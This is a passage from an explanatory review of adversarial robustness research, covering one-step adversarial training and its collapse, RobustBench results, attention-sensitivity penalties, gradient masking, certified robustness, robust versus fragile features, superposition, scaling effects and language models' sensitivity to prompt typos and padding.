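Here d is the dimension of a patch vector, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and C is a constant. Setting τ = 0 gives the bound for clean images. If that bound were e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, setting τ to half the signal's length would raise it to e⁻², or 13.5%.

The middle case suggests why a warm-up might help, since it would give the attention layer time to learn before the perturbations reach full size. But the theorem assumes a constant τ, a perfect attacker and extremely high dimensions, so its relevance to a 12-layer model on ImageNet is uncertain.

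### How one-step training can collapse

Replacing PGD with FGSM reduces the computation to two passes per update. However, it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, often within a single epoch. Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time and can exceed clean accuracy, so a defender who tests only with FGSM would think training was going well.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse to the fixed step size. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same distance, so the model can learn to lower the loss at exactly that distance and leave it high at smaller ones. After one such collapse in training at 8/255, the model did well against FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but badly against perturbations of 2/255.

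The warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the starting image and the gradient at the perturbed image. It is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear between the two images. Training already computes almost everything needed for both gradients, so the signal adds very little computation. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

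SORA, the training method, uses the same information to choose the step size. Let g be the gradient, p its signs and H the matrix of second derivatives. Along the FGSM direction, the loss is approximately

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. If the loss curves downwards, it peaks at α = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp, and a longer step overshoots. Computing H would be far too expensive, so SORA estimates the curvature from g′, the gradient after the step:

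α* = α₀ / (1 − v), with v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

The ratio v is the share of the original slope that remains after the step. With α₀ = 0.02, as in the experiments, α* is about five grey levels if no slope remains and ten if half remains. The method caps α* at 2ε. It takes v from a running average over earlier batches, which avoids extra passes. It then draws each pixel value's step at random between 0 and α*, so the model can't adapt to a single distance.

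The table compares SORA with other one-step methods on a convolutional network at ε = 8/255. PathMNIST is a set of medical images, and ImageNet-100 has 100 of ImageNet's classes.

| Method | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM (more random noise) | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
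| AAER (extra penalty in the loss) | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

SORA's advantage is large on PathMNIST and small on ImageNet-100. Teymourian and colleagues ran each competing method with one published configuration, but they also searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the other datasets. The adaptive step matters most. Without it, SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. The 45.6% is about ten points higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack, so ten-step PGD overstates the defence's strength. SORA also avoided collapse on the other architectures in the study, including a ViT.

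### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. Its introductory paper, *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the standard test and invited outsiders to submit stronger results. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard's results for 14 models, eight of which appear in the table.

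| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 58.9% |
| Swin-B, trained by Liu and colleagues | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ViT-B with a convolutional stem | 76.6% | 54.7% |
| ViT-S with a convolutional stem | 72.6% | 48.1% |
| XCiT-L12 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Swin-B, trained by Mo and colleagues | 74.7% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50, normally trained | 76.5% | 0.0% |

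Singh, Croce and Hein trained the two ViTs in 2023. The convolutional stem in these models replaces the single linear map from pixels to embeddings with a few small convolutional layers. XCiT is a Transformer that computes attention between channels instead of tokens. The two Swin-B models share an architecture and have similar clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack differs by 18 points, so the training recipe can matter more than the choice of model.

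The best of these models loses a quarter of its correct answers when attacks change pixel values by up to four grey levels. Its MeanSparse component failed to improve robustness on CIFAR-10 once attackers adapted to it. The 14 models are only a selection, so 58.9% isn't necessarily the record. Liu and colleagues measured 62.3% for their Swin-L, but on only 1,000 images. The list also leaves out AdvXL, the large-scale training effort behind the robust CLIP encoders that Malik and colleagues used. The AdvXL paper, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), identifies the computation needed to run attacks throughout training as the main obstacle to larger models and datasets.

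### Inside a fine-tuned vision transformer

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied how a ViT-B/16 changes internally when it is fine-tuned to handle perturbed images. They used Gaussian blur or random noise rather than worst-case perturbations chosen by an attacker, so the results concern natural corruption despite the word "adversarial" in the title.

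Fine-tuning on 10,000 strongly blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made almost no difference on noisy or clean images, and training on noise did not improve accuracy on blurred ones. After fine-tuning, the correct class emerged in an earlier layer. Gao and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal vectors into a small number of active features. These features were about as similar between clean and blurred images as before fine-tuning, so the model seems to have improved without learning very different features. It is not yet known whether the same holds for a ViT trained against PGD.

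### Limiting attention's sensitivity

ART, the method by Bouri and colleagues, trains on unmodified inputs and penalises attention that responds strongly to small changes. Let Z[i,f] be entry f of the attention output for token i, and X[j,g] entry g of the incoming vector for token j. ART defines A[i,f,j,g] as an upper bound on the size of the derivative ∂Z[i,f]/∂X[j,g] over all inputs in a given range. If the input changes by δ, then

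|Z[i,f](X + δ) − Z[i,f](X)| ≤ Σ A[i,f,j,g] · |δ[j,g]|, summed over j and g

Suppose two entries change, by 0.1 and 0.2, and their bounds are 0.5 and 1. The output entry can then move by at most 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. To keep such movements small, ART minimises

(1 − λ) · cross-entropy + λ · (sum of all the bounds in all layers)

The results on IMDB with BERT are much better than those of adversarial training. DSRM, another method in the table, estimates the risk from shifts in the data distribution without generating adversarial examples.

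| Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.0% | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| DSRM | 93.4% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 67.2% |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |

On QNLI, ART kept 64.5%, 43.4% and 42.3% under the same attacks, again the best results in the comparison.

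Two details are reasons for caution. ART reportedly took only 1% longer to train than ordinary BERT, but a 200-token text has about two billion bounds for each of BERT's 144 attention heads. The training code must therefore use an approximation that needs far less computation, and the quantity it penalises may not be a bound at all. Bouri and colleagues also report clean accuracies of up to 99.8% on IMDB in a separate study of λ, far above the 91.9% in the main results, and do not explain the difference.

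The image results are weaker evidence. Bouri and colleagues used FGSM and two-step PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, ART raised a small ViT's accuracy under two-step PGD from 22.4% to 48.3%. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same ViT kept 48.0% accuracy with no defence, so this attack is too weak to establish that a defence works. In Shao and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack reduced every undefended ImageNet model's accuracy to zero or near zero with a third of this perturbation budget.

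### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradients don't lead to them. ART could plausibly cause this, because it shrinks the derivatives that gradient attacks follow. In one ViT, the sum of the bounds in a middle layer fell from 833 to 0.04. But a perturbation can still travel through the connections that bypass attention and through the feed-forward networks, which the penalty ignores.

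One of ART's results is a mild warning sign. On CIFAR-100, its small ViT kept 25.5% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack and 26.3% under two-step PGD. Two steps should do at least as much damage as one if the gradients are informative and the attack is well tuned. A longer PGD run with several restarts, or a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, would help show whether these figures overstate the model's robustness.

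Bouri and colleagues ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger without gradients, so masked gradients can't explain the text results. But these attacks search by following small changes in the model's probabilities, so they have little to follow when those probabilities barely change.

In Transformers, rounding can also mask gradients. If a token's attention score is s below the highest one, its weight is at most e⁻ˢ. In 16-bit arithmetic, this rounds to zero once s reaches about 18, and in 32-bit arithmetic, once s reaches about 104. The gradient with respect to a score is proportional to the weight, so it also becomes exactly zero, and the attacker can't use it to tell that raising the score would help. Jain and Dutta described this underflow in vision transformers in 2024. An attacker can get around it by shrinking the scores while computing the gradient, then testing the resulting image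 on the unchanged model.

### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the loss, the gradient computation or the search to deal with it. MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained models, shows why this matters. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations and their gradient.

On CIFAR-10, the MeanSparse add-on seemed to raise a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. Evaluators then ran APGD with BPDA, a technique that keeps the add-on in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function when computing gradients. RobustBench now lists the model with MeanSparse at 68.94%, below the original model. On another RobustBench leaderboard, MeanSparse also fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original model's 42.66%.

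The standard attacks had overestimated the robust accuracy of both defended models by two to three points, enough to make a result slightly below the previous best look like a record. AutoAttack is not tailored to the defence, so its result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Judging robustness from the gradient's structure

A full AutoAttack run is slow, taking Wang and colleagues 5.4 hours for a single Swin-L on 1,000 images. They propose Structural Gradient Alignment, a quick estimate that involves no attack. It is based on the observation that robust models tend to be sensitive along the outlines of objects, while the gradients of fragile models look scattered.

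The method computes one gradient per photograph and keeps only the sign of each entry. It then extracts edges from this sign map and from the photograph, and measures how well the two sets coincide. Ten unlabelled photographs are enough, and they do not have to resemble the model's training data. Scoring 14 models took about 18 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested 38 classifiers and vision-language models. On average, the method ordered 83.7% of model pairs the same way as 50-step PGD, compared with 50% for guessing. The best earlier estimate was 9.4 percentage points worse. Shuffling the positions of the gradient entries lowered agreement to 62.1%, so the spatial pattern carries much of the information. The method was less reliable for plain ViTs, whose gradients look patchy. One ViT that PGD ranked first out of seven usually came fifth with this method.

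All but three of the 38 systems used image models that had undergone adversarial training. The test therefore shows mainly that the score can rank models with a genuine defence, and gives little evidence of whether the score would expose a defence that merely masks the model's gradients. Because the score depends on gradients, a developer could train a model to produce gradients that score well. Wang and colleagues do not prove that alignment implies robustness, and they recommend the method for choosing which models to attack first.

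### Certified robustness

An attack can only show that a model fails on some inputs, whereas a certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction, which gives a lower limit on robust accuracy.

Interval bounds are the simplest approach. If every pixel value lies between two limits, arithmetic gives limits for each value in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the logits. The prediction is safe if the lower limit for its logit exceeds the upper limit for every other logit.

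Attention makes these limits very loose. Suppose all 197 scores in a ViT head lie between −3 and 3. The softmax bound in the ART paper divides the largest possible exponential, e³, by the smallest possible sum, 197 · e⁻³, which gives an upper limit of 205% for a single weight. A more careful formula gives 67%, but it still allows all 197 weights to reach 67% at once, although real weights sum to 100%. Linear bounds reduce this problem by expressing each value's limits as functions of the input. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, whereas linear bounds give exactly 0 because the two terms cancel. Linear bounds take more computation and still widen from layer to layer.

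Bouri and colleagues report certifying 96.9% of ART's predictions on IMDB against embedding changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. This isn't a proof, because they approximated the sensitivity with gradients and only required the predicted class's logit to change by less than its lead. If the lead is 2, a fall of 1.5 meets that requirement, but a rival logit could also rise by 1.5 and overtake it. The figure also counts wrong predictions that stay the same. For changes of up to 0.1, it reaches 99.4%, well above the model's clean accuracy.

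Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, avoids the layer-by-layer analysis. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class would get at least a share p of the votes, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The guarantee holds for any classifier, with a small chance of error because the defender estimates p from a sample.

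Shao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 39.7% for ViT-S/16 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, changes each by only a third of a grey level, so the figure is not comparable with robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255.

For text, the defender can hide random words instead of adding noise. For example, the classifier might see only 20 randomly chosen words in each copy of a 200-word review. If an attacker has replaced four words, about 65% of the copies show none of them and get the same label as before. The attacker can change at most the other 35% of the votes. A label that won 90% of the votes therefore keeps at least 55%, a majority, so the prediction cannot change. With five replaced words, the guaranteed share drops to 49%, which is too low to certify the prediction.

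Other methods replace words with random synonyms, but Bouri and colleagues object that these often rely on the defender knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. Hiding words does not require this knowledge, because the calculation holds for any four replacements. The attacker could even change "good" to "bad", in which case the certificate guarantees a label that may no longer be correct.

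## Why benchmark accuracy does not show resistance

A benchmark estimates how often a model errs on inputs sampled from some source, while robustness depends on the worst input near each sample. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contrasts ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the samples, with adversarial training, which minimises the average of the worst loss within the perturbation budget around each sample.

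A bigger test set improves only the estimate of the first average. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a measured accuracy of 80% is probably within 0.4 points of the model's true average. Suppose the model misclassifies one billionth of the allowed perturbations of every image. A million random perturbations of an image would have only a 0.1% chance of including one that causes an error. The model could score 100% on the benchmark and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

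Clean accuracy is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. But robust accuracy can be much lower, as with the LLaVA model whose accuracy fell from 54.6% to zero under attack.

### A toy case with 10,000 weak features

Tsipras and colleagues designed an artificial task in which this gap is easy to compute. The label y is +1 or −1. Each of d features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so a single feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

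A classifier can add up all the features and predict the sign of the total. The means add up to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 in the direction of the label, while the independent noise in the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The total has the wrong sign only if the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations in the opposite direction, so the classifier is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker then shifts every feature by ε against the label:

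| Shift ε per feature | Mean of the total, towards the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99.87% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 84.1% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.06 | −300 | 0.13% |

The largest of these shifts is only 6% of the noise in a single feature, but the shifts add up because they all point away from the correct label, as in the linear score example for FGSM.

More training data would not help, because adding the features with equal weights is already the most accurate way to use them. Classifiers trained separately on this task would rely on the same weak features, so the same shift would fool them all. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this may hint at why adversarial examples transfer between models.

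Linear classifiers for MNIST digits showed similar behaviour. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to features that correlated weakly with the label. Training only on the strongly correlated features produced a classifier that was robust without adversarial training, but less accurate.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real image datasets contain many features of this kind. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. In the toy case, the average for each weak feature is 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after a shift of 0.06, so these features are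 useful but not robustly useful.

To find out whether models learn such features from photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, for example of a dog, and pick a target class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier labels it a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Store the image with the label "cat".
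4. Train a new model on a whole set of such images, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The target class was either chosen at random for each image or set by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat. The experiment was also repeated on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
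| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%. The result for fixed targets is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy, because a model that had learned the visible shapes from that training set would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the model must have learned something in the perturbations that also occurs in real cat pictures.

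Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, altering the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a model with some robustness, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples, and that a new model trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images.

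Their experiments predate vision transformers. The closest evidence for Transformers comes from *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), which altered image patches until the pictures meant nothing to people. ViTs still relied heavily on features that survived these changes. But the changes were large and needed no attacker, so this supports only the part of the account in which ViTs use predictive patterns that people don't.

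In a comparable case from text, Wallace and colleagues used the word "nobody" to fool classifiers on SNLI, but these models were not Transformers either.

### Features that share directions

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause inside the network, in what researchers call superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

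aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other features i

The sum is interference, and it usually stays small because few features are active in an ordinary input. An attacker can increase it by changing many features slightly, each in the direction that moves the reading of feature j the same way. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising one of them by 0.05 changes the reading by 0.005, but raising all of them by the same amount changes it by 0.5.

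Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal vectors of adversarially trained models more accurately, which is consistent with those models having less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, and they tested no Transformers.

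Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small ViTs on four image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer before the classification head to force the directions for different classes to overlap. From these overlaps, they predicted how an attack that changes the model's classification from, say, truck to car should affect the logits of all the other classes. They then compared these predictions with the effects of real PGD perturbations.

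On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100 dimensions. The narrowest CIFAR-10 model classified poorly, with a clean accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the widest. In ViTs without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the model effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

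Overlap between classes shapes attacks on ViTs that have few dimensions relative to their number of classes, but it explains little about the CIFAR-10 models with more dimensions, which PGD also fooled. ImageNet may suit the theory better, since ViT-Base has 1,000 classes and only 768 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Neither paper tested text models.

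### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The full version of the toy task has one more feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy.

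The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must get at least four-fifths of these right by relying on the weak features over the strong one. An attacker can create the same conflict on the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features. The classifier then follows the weak features again and is wrong at least 80% of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 95% × 20% = 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

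Unlimited data would not remove this trade-off, but the proof covers only one artificial distribution. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so a trade-off is not necessary in general. Researchers do not yet know which of the two distributions photographs resemble. People recognise objects despite small perturbations, which suggests that a model could be both accurate and robust. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models also use fragile features.

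Theorists have proposed several other reasons why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy:

- **The model is too simple.** According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran blamed the loss on model families that are not complex enough. The paper also describes a proof that, as the budget shrinks to zero, adversarial training converges to a classifier with the lowest possible error on clean data.
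- **There is too little data.** *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple settings.
- **Some examples are too hard.** *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the class signal in hard examples is weaker than the budget. Training on more of them raises clean accuracy on such examples but lowers robust accuracy.
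- **Many perturbed images could never occur naturally.** *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that David Stutz and colleagues used this distinction to dispute the conflict. A model can change its answers on images that never occur without losing any clean accuracy.

Experiments by Tsipras and colleagues offer little support for the idea that more data alone would solve the problem. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST, but with more, the clean accuracy of the robust models fell below that of ordinary ones.

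Part of the clean accuracy that vision transformers lose in adversarial training is due to poor training recipes. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a better recipe raised ViT-B's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 62.3% to 69.1% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 28.8% to 34.6%. Swin-B gained about one point on each measure. The improved ViT-B's clean accuracy was still well below the 76% to 85% of normally trained ViT-B models in other studies. For text, FreeLB raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by about a point while also making it more robust.

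Among normally trained models, clean accuracy does not reliably predict robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) found no clear relationship between the two.

### Natural corruptions and crafted perturbations

Some benchmarks test robustness to unusual images rather than to attackers. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs selected with a ResNet-50, so it may be especially hard for ResNets.

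None of these benchmarks adapts its images to the model under test. In the comparison by *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, a small vision transformer called TNT-S had an accuracy of 81.5% on clean images and 43.8% on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, its error was about half that of AlexNet, the usual reference. But five steps of PGD, which does adapt the images to the model, reduced its accuracy to 4.2%. The attack changed each pixel value by at most one grey level, which is far fainter than most ImageNet-C corruptions.

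Robustness benchmarks and adversarial attacks can rank architectures differently. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet did worse than similar ResNets on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but better under PGD attacks. When they pretrained both families on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, the ViTs did better on most corruptions. Liu and colleagues found that Transformers generally handled natural changes better than convolutional networks, but the best normally trained model was a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt.

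### Larger models and more data

Scale sometimes helps against crafted perturbations too. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested perturbations of one grey level, larger models tended to be more robust, although the gains under PGD levelled off above about 300 million parameters. Shao and colleagues found that adding ten Transformer blocks to one ViT variant raised its robust accuracy from 12.9% to 20.8%. The two groups disagree about whether more pretraining data helps.

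In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate 13.4 points lower. Because larger models usually have more training data, the researchers also fitted both factors together, which gave estimated reductions of 0.5 points for data and 12.5 points for model size.

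These "attacks" were random colour changes, geometric masks, altered objects, and the images of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of them used gradients, so the study is weak evidence about PGD, though it is good evidence about unusual images. Its most robust model was the largest DINOv2, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%. But when Pulfer and colleagues tested undefended DINOv2 models with PGD, the accuracy of every one fell below 1%.

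Zimmerli and colleagues also describe earlier work that scaled up adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy increased with model size and data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images fooled people too.

For text, the scaling study by Howe and colleagues used optimised attacks. Its strongest evidence that size helps comes from the Pythia models on IMDB. On a task where models judged which of two words was longer, clean accuracy rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, but robustness did not improve. On the spam task, the smallest and largest models both had clean accuracy of at least 98%, so accuracy gave almost no information about differences in robustness.

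Howe and colleagues also found that, with adversarial training, if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker's success rate rose at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually have the advantage with very large models, but this is an extrapolation.

### Typos, padding and rewording

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models' benchmark scores depend on the form of a question. They changed prompts without changing the correct answers. The table shows the average drop in score across six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most damaging change of each type. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

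| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues put the largest drop at about 21%. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a tool for making such changes, cites a maximum of 12% from the same study, probably from an earlier version. Except with GPT-5, actual rewording did little harm, possibly because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to process. Newer models have since replaced both commercial ones.

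A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A swap between two closely matched models counts as an altered ranking, so this figure doesn't mean that the order usually changed greatly. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation changed it less, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

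These scores still average over questions, and an attacker can choose a different change for each question. Suppose two models each score 80% on all ten versions of a 100-question test. The first answers the same 80 questions correctly every time. The second answers each question correctly in eight versions and incorrectly in two, with its errors spread evenly so that it misses 20 questions in each version. If an attacker can pick the version of each question, the first model still scores 80%, but the second scores 0%.

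Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance within them. Variance within questions was about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It also includes random variation in the models' answers, since each test ran only once. Tran reports a similar effect from swapping easily confused words. The swaps changed about 50 answers per model but left average accuracy almost unchanged, because newly wrong and newly right answers cancelled out.

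Accuracy on a fixed list of changes is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because an attacker could use every change on the list, combine them, or search for others. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to Qwen3 8B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by up to about 45%, far more than with single changes. An optimised attack also gives only an upper bound, but usually a much tighter one than a short list of typos does.

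The bound also assumes that the changes preserve the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues found that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the information needed to answer. Tran used a language model to check the stricter condition that the meaning stayed the same, and only 74% of word-level changes passed.
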